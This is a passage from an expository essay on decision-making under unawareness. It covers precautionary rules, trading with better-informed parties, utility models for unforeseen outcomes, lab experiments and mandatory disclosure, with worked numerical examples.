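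The secure option need not be inaction. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that continuing with existing climate policies risks severe surprises, such as a sudden release of methane from the tundra or a shutdown of the ocean circulation that drives the Gulf Stream. He considers the costs of cutting emissions much better understood. He estimates that a 90 per cent cut between 2010 and 2050 would lead to a loss of 1.8 to 4.2 per cent of GDP, and thinks large surprises in this cost are unlikely. He therefore treats stabilising the climate as the status quo option, even though it requires a large change in policy.

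Quiggin also applies the modified principle to the choice of a target for greenhouse gases. If governments stabilise concentrations at 450 parts per million and then make an unpleasant discovery, emergency measures might lower the effective concentration by about 50 parts per million quickly and by up to 100 in the medium term. A higher target would leave less room for this fallback. He concedes that these measures would be expensive and could have unforeseen side effects.

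These replies free the principle from contradiction, but they also narrow its use. If every option in a dispute is open to surprises, the principle gives no guidance. The decision-maker must also use an incomplete model to judge which option is secure. A person who thinks nature is benign may regard an old practice as free of surprises only because nobody has studied it. Someone who disagreed with Quiggin could likewise point out that economists have met surprises before and may have overlooked a large cost of cutting emissions. The biases Sunstein lists are therefore still relevant, because they can affect which option a person treats as secure.

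### Refusing to trade

Grant and Quiggin apply the same approach to the share sale. The buyer knows about the innovation, which the owner has not considered and which would make selling a loss for him. By symmetry, she has inductive support for the proposition that he knows of something she has not considered that would make buying a loss for her. Grant and Quiggin's rule is to refuse a trade whenever induction supports such a proposition. The owner can reason the same way, and if either of them follows the rule, the sale does not take place.

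Both suspicions are correct, but the rule helps only the buyer. With the earlier probabilities, a refusal saves her an average of 8 and costs the owner the same amount. The rule is ecologically rational for her but not for him, and neither can tell whether it is helping or hurting them.

Grant and Quiggin answer the objection that someone who reasons like this would never trade with anybody whose awareness differs from hers. They reply that the problem arises only when there are no gains from trade, as in the share sale. If both sides think, given what they know, that a trade benefits them both, they generally have no reason to expect that full awareness would remove the mutual benefit. For example, a shopkeeper's willingness to sell bread is not a sign that he knows something bad about it.

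This reply is convincing about whether a trade is worth making, but less so about who gains from it. Suppose a firm is worth 100 to its owner and 130 to a buyer who can put it to better use. The buyer pays 115 and expects to gain 15. She has not thought of a lawsuit that has probability 0.5 and would cost whoever owns the firm 50. With the lawsuit included, the firm is worth 75 to the seller and 105 to the buyer. The trade still creates a surplus of 30, but the seller gains 40 and the buyer loses 10.

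Most of the people who lose in the earlier examples also have ordinary reasons to trade. The insurance customer wants cover, the professor wants a job and the hotel guest needs a bed. Refusing only trades that offer no mutual benefit therefore does not protect them, and refusing every trade in which the other side may know more would leave them without insurance, work or a room. The modified precautionary principle suggests a compromise. The buyer of the firm could insist on a right to hand it back for a known fee, which would limit her loss even if she could not name the lawsuit.

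### Where surprises are welcome

The inductive argument does not always favour caution. If an agent's past surprises in some area have mostly been good, it favours options whose results she cannot fully foresee. Grant and Quiggin give the example of a funder choosing between a development project she understands well and several research projects that look worse on everything she can foresee.

Suppose the development project has a value of 0 and the best-looking research project a value of −2. The funder sets a research budget of 3, meaning she will accept an expected loss of up to 3 for the sake of discoveries she cannot describe. She therefore excludes the development project and funds the research. If unforeseen discoveries add 5 on average, the research project is worth 3 in the full model.

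Grant and Quiggin assume that discoveries never make a project worse, and they give two conditions for the rule to be ecologically rational. The average value of unforeseen discoveries across the research projects must be at least as large as the budget, and their value must tend to be higher for projects that look better in advance. These conditions make success likely but not certain, because the best-looking project could be an exception to the tendency.

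### What the agent cannot calculate

The project's decision-maker can follow either precautionary principle without knowing about the high-damage hazard, but she cannot work out whether following it is worthwhile. In her own model, a rule that changes her decision can never raise her expected payoff and will usually lower it. Changing only the size of the high damage gives these results:

| High damage | Approve without a study | Reject without a study | Study first |
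|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 150 | −4.4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Her own model | 6 | 0 | 5 |

When the high damage is 60, the naive plan is the best of the three, even though she would reject the project if she knew about the overlooked hazard. The modified form does better than the naive plan only if the high damage exceeds 62.5, and the strong form only if it exceeds 95, but she can see only the last row of the table.

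Grant and Quiggin reply that she can judge a rule by its past performance in similar settings. How well this works depends on the rule. If she always rejects projects without studying them, she never finds out what they would have done, and her record contains only zeros. If she studies them first, she learns about the hazards of the projects she rejects as well as those she approves. The modified form therefore produces some of the evidence she needs to assess it, but under the strong form she could reject good projects indefinitely without noticing.

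### Records that mislead

Experience can also make a dangerous practice look safe. A naive decision-maker who approves ten independent projects like the one in the example has a 43 per cent chance (0.92 to the tenth power) of never incurring the high damage. If she never does, her projects will have yielded about 7.4 each on average, more than the 6 she expected, so her record will give her no reason to suspect a plan whose true value is −4.4.

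A decision-maker who relies on the surprises she remembers may be cautious about the wrong things. Grant and Quiggin's definition of inductive support does not depend on how often surprises occurred or how much harm they did, so one vivid disaster supports the suspicion that her model leaves something out as fully as fifty would. Sunstein notes that people pay most attention to the hazards that come easily to mind, which is why air travel worries them more than heat waves do.

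Grant and Quiggin accept that induction is never conclusive. A person aged 20 has always been younger than 21, but soon will not be. Two well-supported generalisations can also conflict, as when an American president seeks re-election with low approval ratings and a growing economy. But they argue that deduction is no safer for an agent with limited awareness, because she must first decide that her model is adequate, and she cannot decide that by deduction alone. This is a good reason to use induction, but it does not tell her which past cases resemble the present one. The buyer of a firm may have bought fifty cars without a surprise and two houses with several. Whether induction leads her to expect surprises from the firm depends on whether she compares it with the cars or the houses.

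### An opponent who knows the rule

The hazards of a building project do not depend on how the decision-maker reasons, but a seller can adapt his offers to her rule of caution. Grant and Quiggin prove that an equilibrium still exists in their games, where each player takes account of the others' rules. They do not work through a case in which someone designs an offer to get past such a rule.

One way to do so is to make the offer look simple. If the buyer trusts her model whenever a problem seems straightforward, the seller gains by offering a ticket with two visible outcomes and no fine print. He can also deal with her honestly in several small transactions first. These give her inductive grounds to believe that she understands simple trades with him, and he can then exploit that belief in a large one.

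He might also offer her a false fallback. In the project example, the modified form works because a surprise costs the decision-maker only 1. Suppose that the developer promises that she can cancel after the study for nothing more than its cost, but that a term she has not considered raises her loss to 10. Her average result falls from 2.6 to

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.

Under the strong form, she would have got 0. The fallback protects her only if she is right about the most she can lose, and that belief may also rest on an incomplete model.

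Other opponents gain by making the regulator more cautious. A rival who wants a project stopped can remind her that it may have hazards nobody has thought of. The warning is easy to make, and nobody can refute it. Sunstein describes European farmers who invoke precaution to hold back American competitors, who are more likely to rely on genetically modified crops. A regulator who follows the strong form may reject a sound project because of such a warning. If she follows the modified form, she pays only for a study, though a persistent rival can make her pay for more.

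These two kinds of exploitation differ in how much they can make her lose. A seller who gets past her rule can make her lose as much as the omitted possibility allows. A rival who triggers the strong form can make her miss a gain, but he cannot leave her with less than the value of the secure option, if that option really is secure. He profits only if he has a stake in her refusal, as the farmers do. The ticket seller has no such stake and earns nothing if she refuses.

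## Giving unknown outcomes a place in the utility calculation

A rule of caution keeps the ticket buyer from acting on her valuation of 50 but does not change the valuation. Several economists have proposed theories that do change it. In these theories, the agent allows for what she has not thought of when she works out what an option is worth, so she can weigh her caution against a price.

### A utility for "none of the above"

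In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) add an item called x, meaning "none of the above", to the agent's list of consequences. It may stand for one unimagined consequence, for many, or for none. A state now specifies which consequence on this longer list each action would lead to. If the agent knows that each of two medicines can succeed or fail, adding x gives nine states, and in five of them at least one medicine does something nobody foresaw.

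The agent gives each state a probability and maximises expected utility as usual. The value of an action is

value = Σ P(c) × u(c) + P(x) × u(x).

The sum Σ runs over the listed consequences c. P(c) is the probability that the action leads to c, and u(c) is the utility of c. P(x) is the probability that the action leads to something unlisted, and u(x) is the utility the agent assigns to that outcome. An agent that fears the unknown assigns a low u(x), while one that is excited by it assigns a high u(x). A naive agent is the special case in which P(x) is zero.

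An observer can find P(x) by offering the agent bets on discovery. If she is indifferent between a bet that pays 100 if something unlisted happens and a lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.1, her P(x) is 0.1. The parties can settle the bet because everyone can see afterwards whether the outcome was on the list.

Finding u(x) is harder, because nobody can deliver an unlisted consequence unless one has been discovered. Karni and Vierø therefore let an option yield x only in states where a discovery occurs. The observer asks how the agent ranks the newly discovered consequence, whatever it is, against known consequences in those states. If she is indifferent between that consequence and losing 100, u(x) is −100.

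Her choices can also reveal her suspicion indirectly. Suppose that success has utility 1 and failure 0, and that an old drug succeeds with probability 0.6 and has been used for so long that nobody expects unforeseen effects. A new drug succeeds with probability 0.63, fails with probability 0.27 and does something unforeseen with probability 0.1. If she has to bet on one of the drugs working, she bets on the new one. An agent who considered only success and failure would also take the new drug. But she values it at 0.63 + 0.1 × u(x), where u(x) is the utility she assigns to the unforeseen outcome, so she takes the old drug if u(x) is below −0.3. Karni and Vierø treat betting on one drug and taking the other as evidence that she is aware of her unawareness.

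### What a reserve does for the ticket buyer

Suppose the ticket buyer reserves a probability of 0.1 for an unknown outcome worth −100 and splits the other 0.9 equally between A and B. She now values the ticket at

0.45 × 100 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = 35.

With a reserve of r, the value is 50 − 150r. The table shows the effect of a reserve of 0.1 when she cannot tell the ticket worth 20 from a sound ticket, which has no state C and is worth 50.

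| Offer | Average result if she buys | Without a reserve | With a reserve of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad ticket at 45 | −25 | Buys | Refuses |
| Bad ticket at 30 | −10 | Buys | Buys |
| Sound ticket at 45 | 5 | Buys | Refuses |
| Sound ticket at 30 | 20 | Buys | Buys |

At a price of 45, the reserve saves her 25 on each bad ticket and costs her 5 on each sound one, so it saves her money overall if more than one ticket in six is bad. A seller who knows about the reserve can still offer the bad ticket at 34. The reserve halves his maximum gain, from just under 30 to just under 15. A reserve of 0.2 would remove his gain entirely, but she would then turn down every sound ticket priced above 20.

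The same pessimism hurts her when she sells. If she owns a sound ticket, she values it at 35 and will sell it for 36 to a buyer who knows that it has no state C. Walker and Dietz describe Alon (2015) as using a milder pessimism, in which an extra, unforeseen state pays the worst result that the option gives in any other state. The worst result she has listed is 0, so with a probability of 0.1 for the extra state she would still pay up to 45 for a ticket.

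Karni and Vierø allow the reserve to shrink, grow or stay the same after a discovery. It can shrink when explorers map a new region of the Earth, because less remains to be found, and grow after a discovery like the structure of DNA, which made biologists feel more ignorant than before. Suppose the buyer pays 30 for the bad ticket and the seller then tells her about C, to which she gives its true probability of 0.2. If she decides that the reserve was for C, she drops it, values the ticket at 20 and loses 10 by selling it back. If she also keeps the reserve at 0.1, the probabilities of A and B fall to 0.35 each, so she values the ticket at 5 and loses 25. The seller therefore gains more by leaving her with the impression that there is worse to come.

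### Making the reserve depend on the seller

The buyer reserves 0.1 for unknown outcomes of the ticket whoever is selling it, because her model does not include the possibility that a seller knows of C and chose the ticket for that reason. Karni and Vierø let P(x) differ between actions, as it does for the two drugs, so she could reserve more when buying from a dealer than from a friend. But their theory does not require this, since it takes her beliefs about the unknown as given.

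To work out the reserve, suppose one ticket in ten is bad, the rest are sound, and every seller asks 45. A seller who needs cash and has never thought of C offers whatever ticket he has, but one who knows of C offers only bad tickets, since he would lose 5 by selling a sound one.

| Probability that the seller knows of C | Share of bad tickets among such offers | Correct reserve | Average value of the ticket |
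|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 20 |

She should buy at 45 only from the first seller. A reserve of 0.1 is far too high for the first seller, about right for the second, and half of what she needs for the third.

She cannot fill in this table herself, because it includes C. But she can record how far her past purchases fell short of what she expected, separately for sellers who know the business better than she does and for those who do not. She can then take the average shortfall for each kind of purchase off the price, without having to name the cause. She can also treat an offer as evidence. A dealer who drops his price from 45 to 34 after hearing that she will pay no more than 35 has shown that he is willing to sell the ticket for 34, so her reserve should rise.

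Vierø later dropped the assumption that every unknown is equally good or bad. For a single action a, the value becomes

value(a) = Σ P(c) × u(c) + Σ π(s) × u(s, a).

The second sum runs over the states s in which action a leads to an unlisted outcome. Here π(s) is the probability of state s, and u(s, a) is how good or bad the agent expects that outcome to be.

Vierø gives the example of a person choosing between two vaccines that have different names but identical scientific descriptions. The person expects any surprise from the first to be pleasant and any surprise from the second to be unpleasant, so she would take the first but would rather have no vaccine than the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" would think she had contradicted herself. The observer can detect such a person by finding two options that give the same known result in every state but one, and something unlisted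 in the remaining state. If she prefers one option to the other, she distinguishes at least two kinds of unknown outcome. The test cannot show how many kinds she distinguishes, because a middling unknown affects choice exactly as a mixture of the best and the worst would.

This version lets the ticket buyer be suspicious on both sides of a trade. She can value an unknown at −100 when someone offers her a ticket and at 200 when someone wants to buy hers. With a reserve of 0.1, she then buys only below 35 and sells only above 65. Vierø notes that there may be as many kinds of unknown as there are actions. This added freedom makes it possible to describe a prudent buyer, but it gives her no reason to be prudent. The theory would fit her equally well if she reversed the two values, or if she trusted dealers and feared her friends.

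### Aversion to what one does not understand

*A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2018) starts with an agent whose states are too coarse to determine the payoffs of her actions. For example, an oil trader who can buy $1 million of futures thinks of two contingencies, peace and war in the Middle East. She thinks the price of a barrel could end up anywhere from $70 to $115 in peace and from $85 to $130 in war, but she cannot say what would determine where in each range it falls. In Walker and Dietz's terms, an agent understands an action if each of her states determines its payoff, so the trader does not understand buying futures.

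With finitely many possible payoffs, the value of an action a is

value(a) = Σ π(s) × u( Σ μ(w | s) × φ(w(a)) ).

The outer sum runs over the states s, with probabilities π(s). In each state, w is one possible list of what every action pays, w(a) is the payoff of a on that list, and μ(w | s) is the probability of that list if s occurs. The function φ represents her attitude to payoff differences she cannot explain. The function u then converts the result so that u(φ(z)) is her ordinary utility for a sum of money z in lotteries with known odds.

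If ordinary utility is simply money, u undoes φ. Let φ be the square root. A coin toss for 0 or 100 is worth 50 to her. Now take an asset that in every state might pay 0 or 100, equally likely, for reasons she cannot identify. It is worth only

(0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √100)² = 25.

Walker and Dietz call this ignorance aversion. When utility equals money, it means that φ is concave, so each extra unit of payoff adds less to φ than the one before. If she also dislikes ordinary risk, φ must be more concave than her ordinary utility function.

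Walker and Dietz identify these functions using bets on what other actions will pay. If the trader would pay for a token worth $100 when the futures return more than $1.1 million in peacetime, and also for one worth $100 when they return less in peacetime, she does not think that peace determines which return she will get. Walker and Dietz infer μ and φ from her choices among such bets, and π and her ordinary utility from lotteries with known odds.

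Ignorance aversion can also lead to choices that violate expected utility theory. The trader knows that a horse will win its race if it has recovered from tendinitis and lose otherwise, so she understands bets on the horse. She may prefer a bet that pays $100 if the horse wins to one that pays $100 if the futures return more than $1.1 million. She may also prefer a bet that pays $100 if the horse loses to one that pays $100 if the futures return $1.1 million or less. Under expected utility theory, the first preference implies that she thinks the horse's win is more likely than the high return, and the second implies that she thinks it is less likely. Walker and Dietz think she can defend both choices by her preference for bets she understands. They concede that the full procedure for testing their assumptions is probably infeasible in most practical settings.

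φ affects the ticket buyer's valuation only if she suspects that she doesn't fully understand the ticket. If she believes that A and B settle what it pays, she pays up to 50, however concave φ is. Suppose instead she suspects that in either state the ticket might cost her 100, with probability 0.1. Without ignorance aversion, that suspicion lowers her value to 35, as the reserve did. If φ(z) is √(z + 100), state A is worth (0.9 × √200)² − 100 = 62 to her and state B is worth (0.9 × √100)² − 100 = −19, so the ticket is worth 21.5. She now refuses it at 30 as well as at 45. She also values a sound ticket at 21.5, because φ increases the effect of whatever suspicion she already has but doesn't help her tell which tickets deserve it.

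In a more general version, φ can vary with the source of the uncertainty, so the oil trader's caution can depend on the subject. She may be more comfortable with oil than with a technology share index, although she fully understands neither. If she is less cautious where she feels more expert, a seller can exploit this by offering her the flawed oil contract rather than one on the share index.

### Limited awareness as a set of probabilities

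In *Ambiguity and awareness*, Grant and colleagues represent limited awareness by giving the agent several probability distributions. Their main example is a policy-maker facing an epidemic. She can order a quarantine, which works with probability 4/5 and is worth 1/2 if it works, or run a cheap hygiene campaign, which is worth 1 if it works. Failure is worth 0. The campaign's chance of success depends partly on whether households are small, a factor that has not occurred to her. But she has seen trials from several countries, and their results differ by more than chance would explain.

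Let π* be the probabilities a fully aware agent would have, and let t be one way for the overlooked propositions to turn out true or false. The policy-maker's set of distributions is

Π = all weighted averages of the distributions π*(· | t),

where π*(· | t) gives the probabilities of the states she does distinguish, if t holds. With small households, the campaign works with probability 7/11, and with large ones 9/26. Her set therefore contains every probability of success from about 0.35 to 0.64.

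The set of distributions, Π, can be inferred from the decision-maker's unambiguous preferences. She unambiguously prefers one option to another if she still prefers it after both are mixed with any third option in any proportion. This happens exactly when the preferred option has the higher expected utility under every distribution in Π. When she receives new information, she updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. As her awareness grows, Π generally shrinks, and at full awareness it contains only one distribution.

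When members of the set rank the options differently, she needs a further rule to choose between them. Under one common rule, she judges each option by its lowest expected utility. The campaign then scores 0.35 and the quarantine 0.4, so she orders the quarantine. If she were aware of household size and gave small households their correct probability of 11/24, the campaign's expected utility would be 23/48, or about 0.48. By choosing cautiously, she loses about 0.08 in utility on average.

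In trade, the same rule can give better protection than either a reserve or ignorance aversion. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if a firm's profits are high and nothing if they are low. The chance of high profits is 0.7 without a lawsuit and 0.2 with one, and the trader has never thought of lawsuits. If she accepts only trades that at least break even under every distribution in her set, she buys at 20 or less and sells at 70 or more. A partner who knows whether there is a lawsuit cannot profit from her on average, because she at least breaks even on every trade she accepts, with or without a lawsuit. But she also refuses every trade between 20 and 70. If a lawsuit has probability 0.4, the ticket is worth 50, yet she refuses to buy it at 45.

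This protection works only if she has the right range of probabilities, even though she cannot state the reasons for it. Grant and colleagues guarantee this with an axiom that ties her preferences to those of a fully aware agent. In practice she would need records from firms with lawsuits as well as firms without, and a seller who supplies the records can leave the bad ones out. The lawsuit in this example also changes only the odds of high profits, not what the ticket pays. Grant and colleagues distinguish this case from models that leave states out. The buyer who has never conceived of state C has a single distribution over A and B, and she will still pay up to 50.

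### An argument that no rule can be fully rational

*A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the whole project of finding a rational rule for such an agent. It models her beliefs, much as Grant and colleagues do, as a set of distributions that she cannot combine into one. It then imposes three requirements:

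- Consequentialism: how she chooses depends only on what her set says about the outcomes of each action.
- Permutation: if two actions swap consequences, they swap the probabilities with which she chooses them.
- Reflective stability: if she can decide as she normally would or hand the decision to someone who would decide differently, she keeps it, unless the two would have the same consequences.

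Suppose she wants a particular event to happen, and her set has two members. In the first, action A makes the event certain and action B makes it impossible. In the second, the effects of A and B are reversed. Swapping the consequences of A and B leaves the set unchanged, so by permutation and consequentialism she must choose each action with probability 1/2.

Now she can either decide for herself or delegate to someone who picks A with probability 3/4. A second problem starts with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, someone faces the original choice. If it lands tails, the event is certain according to the first member and impossible according to the second, whatever anyone does. The delegate in this problem always picks B.

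| Problem | Who decides | Chance of the event, first member | Chance of the event, second member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin | She does | 50% | 50% |
| No coin | Delegate | 75% | 25% |
| Coin first | She does | 75% | 25% |
| Coin first | Delegate | 50% | 50% |

Reflective stability requires her to decide for herself in both problems. This means she picks the 50/50 row over the 75/25 row in the first problem, and the 75/25 row over the 50/50 row in the second. But the two problems offer the same pair of consequences, so consequentialism requires her to choose the same row in both.

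One reader objected that the two actions can't swap consequences if letting something happen guarantees a disaster and preventing it guarantees safety. The author replied that the argument compares two separate problems, as if someone had switched the cables behind two buttons, and the reader accepted this. The author also suggests some ways out. Reflective stability may need a subtler definition, or perhaps it makes no sense to be so unaware that a yes-or-no question has no probability, or there may even be no right way to behave.

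The contradiction arises only if the set has more than one member. Karni and Vierø's agent has a single distribution. If she gives the two members equal weight, every row of the table gives the event a 50 per cent chance, so reflective stability gives no reason to favour one row over another. An agent who keeps the set can avoid the contradiction by settling her whole policy before the coin lands, like the updateless agent in the game of Chicken. She would plan to choose B after heads, to balance what might happen after tails. This gives up consequentialism as the essay applies it, because after heads she would choose B for certain even though she would face the original problem again. The argument therefore shows that keeping a set of distributions requires giving something up, which is a weaker conclusion than the essay's title suggests. It also concerns an agent who can describe both possibilities,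 so it applies to the trader with the range from 20 to 70 more than to the buyer who has never thought of C.

### Whether surprises make people more cautious

Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery leaves the agent's attitude to known risks unchanged, so any new caution must come from how she regards the unknown. Two experiments are relevant to this assumption. In the first, reported in *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015) had more than 500 people choose between a sure sum and a lottery in 32 periods. For the first 16 periods, one group knew everything about the lottery, a second knew the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and a third knew only some of the outcomes and no probabilities. In the last 16, all groups faced the same choices with full information, and the third group chose lotteries with widely spread payoffs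 less often than the others did.

Ma and Schipper (2016), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, added an initial phase, identical to the last, to compare each person's choices before and after exposure. They also separated people who knew they were missing some outcomes from people who did not. Karni and Vierø report that Ma and Schipper could not reject the hypothesis that attitudes to risk stay the same.

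Ma and Schipper attribute the difference to the earlier design, which they think probably left people suspecting that the experimenters were still hiding something. If so, Mengel and colleagues measured a fear of further surprises that carried over into choices that contained none, much as a buyer with a fixed reserve refuses a sound ticket. In both experiments, the lotteries came from experimenters who had no stake in which one a participant took, so neither shows whether people become more wary of a seller who profits from what they have overlooked than of a lottery that surprised them.

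## Making the more aware party disclose

When the ticket buyer sets aside a reserve for unknown outcomes, she is guessing at something the seller already knows. She would do better if he told her about C before she paid. Economists have a well-known argument that sellers reveal what they know without being forced to, but it depends on buyers noticing when a seller keeps quiet.

### Silence as bad news

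The argument goes back to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. Suppose restaurants are worth 30, 20 or 10 to a diner, in equal numbers. Each owner has an official rating that he can post or keep to himself but cannot fake. If nobody posted a rating, diners would value every restaurant at the average of 20, so the owners of restaurants worth 30 would post theirs. The restaurants without a posted rating would then be worth 15 on average, so the owners of those worth 20 would post theirs too. Diners could then infer that any restaurant without a posted rating is worth 10.

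Economists call this process unraveling. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) illustrates it with a prediction by the economist George Akerlof about insurers that offer to track their customers' driving. Careful drivers will accept the tracker to get a lower premium. Premiums for everyone else will then rise, because insurers will know that drivers without a tracker tend to have more accidents.

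*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) considers a customer who has never heard of the rating. Her beliefs do not change when the owner posts nothing, because she does not know that he had anything to post. An owner whose rating would lower her opinion therefore does not post it. In the example, she still values the worst restaurants at 20, twice what they are worth.

Staying silent protects the owner of a bad restaurant less if a diner who doesn't know that ratings exist compares several restaurants. She learns about ratings from the first one she sees, and can then wonder why the place next door has none. Silence is safest for a seller when none of his rivals has good news about the same attribute.

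### A market with a hidden feature

Heifetz and colleagues analyse such silence in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness* (2021). Li and Schipper test the prediction with a simple market in *Disclosure under Unawareness* (2017). A seller offers a good at $4 a unit, and a buyer buys between one and four units. The good has quality 2 or 3 and either feature a or feature b. The seller knows the quality and the feature. He can be vague about them, but he cannot rule out the truth.

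Feature a makes a good of quality 3 more useful to the buyer and a good of quality 2 less useful. If she has not thought of the feature, she values the good as if it had feature b. The table shows what she buys once she knows the quality.

| Good | Units if she knows the feature | Her payoff | Seller's revenue | Units if she is unaware of it | Her payoff | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
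| Quality 2, feature a | 1 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Quality 2, feature b | 2 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Quality 3, feature b | 3 | 18 | 12 | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| Quality 3, feature a | 4 | 20 | 16 | 3 | 14 | 12 |

A seller earns 4 more by mentioning the feature if he has the good in the last row, but 4 more by keeping quiet if he has the good in the first row. In the second case, his silence costs the buyer 6.

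Prudent rationalizability predicts play by eliminating strategies in rounds. A strategy survives a round if it is the best choice under some belief that gives a positive probability to everything the other player might still do. If only the quality matters, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A buyer who hears "2 or 3" might buy two units or three, depending on how likely she thinks each quality is.
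2. A seller with quality 3 cannot exclude the chance that she would buy only two, so he tells her the quality.
3. The buyer works this out and takes "2 or 3" to mean 2.

After more rounds of the same reasoning, a buyer who knows that the feature exists works it out. An unaware buyer works out only the quality, because she sees nothing else the seller could have told her. The seller therefore never mentions the feature when the good has quality 2 and feature a.

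### Results from the laboratory

Li and Schipper ran this game with 378 participants at the University of California, Davis. In the first 15 rounds, only the quality varied, and participants switched at random between buying and selling. The feature appeared in round 16. In half the sessions, the experimenters told both sides about it. In the other half, they told only the seller, who could decide whether to tell the buyer.

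The theory predicts a difference only for goods with quality 2 and feature a. When both sides knew about the feature, the information came out and the buyer acted on it in 15 of 35 cases. When only the seller knew, this happened in 5 of 23. The difference is in the predicted direction, but one at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve if the treatments had the same effect. Both figures are also far from the theory's predictions of 35 and 0. More than half the buyers who knew about the feature did not benefit from unraveling, so unawareness is only one reason why silence works.

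In a later version, Li and Schipper (2025) report that their results fit the prediction, but they attribute the effect to buyers who became confused when sellers naively told them about the feature. The theory describes a different failure, in which the seller keeps quiet and the buyer suspects nothing.

The instructions may have added to the confusion. Li and Schipper also ran sessions in China, and the *Online Appendix for "Disclosure under Unawareness"* (2025) reproduces the screens. When both sides learned of the feature from the experimenters, the buyer read on her screen that anything the seller said about it had to be true. Her screen lacked this assurance when she first learned of the feature from the seller's message, so she might reasonably have doubted him or not known what to make of the message.

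### Requiring disclosure by law

A government can require sellers to disclose. Li, Peitz and Zhao study a firm that sells to some consumers who are aware of a product attribute and some who are not. They find that mandatory disclosure makes unaware consumers better off, as long as it does not change the decision to enter the market. They distinguish policies that raise consumers' awareness from those that require full disclosure.

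In the restaurant example, a campaign that told diners about ratings would be enough in theory, because unraveling would then lead owners to disclose them. Li and Schipper's results suggest that it would often fall short in practice, since many pairs failed to reach full disclosure even when the buyer knew about the feature. A rule requiring every owner to post his rating does not depend on diners drawing the right conclusion from silence.

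Buyers may still not understand what the seller discloses. *Unaware consumers and disclosure of deficiencies* (Schmitt and Bruckner, 2022) distinguishes consumers who know that a product can have deficiencies from those who also have the expertise to work out how serious they are. Sellers can exploit a lack of expertise. In an experiment where senders had to report, *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) found evidence that people make reports needlessly complex to hide information.

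A law that lists the attributes sellers must disclose can also cover only those its drafters thought of. A rule that sellers must reveal pending lawsuits would not have helped the ticket buyer unless someone had foreseen state C. A broader duty to reveal "anything relevant" avoids this problem, but a court would then have to decide what the seller knew and whether it mattered.

### Putting the burden of proof on the proponent

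A regulator can avoid listing hazards by refusing to approve any project until its proponent has studied it. The Wingspread statement of the precautionary principle places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, and Grant and Quiggin model this as a game between the proponent and the regulator. The game uses the project described earlier, but the proponent now decides whether to commission the study. The proponent pays for the study and receives the benefit if the project goes ahead, while other people bear any damage. The regulator wants the best result for society, including the proponent.

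With the earlier figures, the project brings a benefit of 10 and the study costs 1. The study has a 60 per cent chance of reporting the low-damage hazard, in which case the regulator approves the project. Otherwise she rejects it. If she insists on a study, the proponent can expect

0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × (−1) = 5,

which is better than the 0 he gets without one.

| Regulator's rule for unstudied projects | Proponent | Everyone else | Society |
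|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | −14.4 | −4.4 |
| Reject | 5 | −2.4 | 2.6 |

A naive regulator follows the first rule, so the proponent has no reason to pay for a study that could only lead her to reject the project. Grant and Quiggin analyse four cases, which differ in who suspects that there are hazards they have not considered:

| Who suspects a gap | What the proponent does | What the regulator does |
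|---|---|---|
| Neither | No study | Approves |
| Only the proponent | No study | Approves |
| Only the regulator | Commissions a study if he foresees her rule | Decides on the study's findings, or rejects if there is none |
| Both | Commissions a study if he follows the modified precautionary principle, but not if he follows the strong form | The same |

The second row shows that a proponent's doubts do not protect the public if he does not bear the damage. In the third row, he expects the study to find nothing new, so he thinks it will bring him 9 when the correct figure is 5. The regulator still gets the study from him, because her rule works whether or not he shares her suspicion.

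None of these cases includes a proponent who already knows about the high-damage hazard, but the game is easy to extend to one. If the regulator is naive, the proponent keeps quiet and gains 10. If the regulator rejects unstudied projects, a proponent who knows only the probabilities commissions the study for an expected gain of 5. A proponent who also knows which type of hazard his project has pays for a study only when the hazard is the low-damage one. Society then gains 0.6 × 5 = 3 instead of 2.6, because nobody pays to study projects that the regulator would reject.

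### Studies that miss the hazard, and what they cost

Grant and Quiggin assume that the study always identifies the hazard, but a fully aware proponent would prefer a study that could miss it. Suppose that he can spend 1 on a study that looks only for the low-damage hazard, and that the regulator accepts it because she knows of no other hazard. She then approves the project every time, so he gets 9 and society loses 5.4, which is 1 more than if she had asked for no study. To prevent this, she could appoint the investigators herself or let opponents of the project suggest what they should look for.

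If a project's only hazard is already in the regulator's model, even an honest study lowers the project's payoff from 6 to 5. The rule therefore loses 1 on each such project and gains 7 on each project like the original example. It raises the total payoff if more than one project in eight has the overlooked hazard, though the regulator has no direct way to know this share.

The proponent may also commission studies that cost more than they are worth to society. Grant and Quiggin note that he has a stronger incentive to commission studies than a single decision-maker would, because he gets the benefit of an approved project without bearing its damage. In the example, he gains from any study that costs less than 0.6 × 10 = 6, but society gains only if the cost is below 0.6 × (10 − 4) = 3.6, because an approved project still causes average damage of 4. If a study costs 5, he can expect to gain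 1, while society loses 1.4 on average compared with dropping the project.

### Paying people to reveal what others have missed

The regulator can refuse permission, but many buyers have no such power. Buyers may also face several people who have each thought of something different. In these cases, economists look for a payment rule that makes disclosure worthwhile. According to Pram and Schipper's *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), the menus of contracts that Francetich and Schipper study may not give suppliers enough reason to reveal what the buyer has overlooked.

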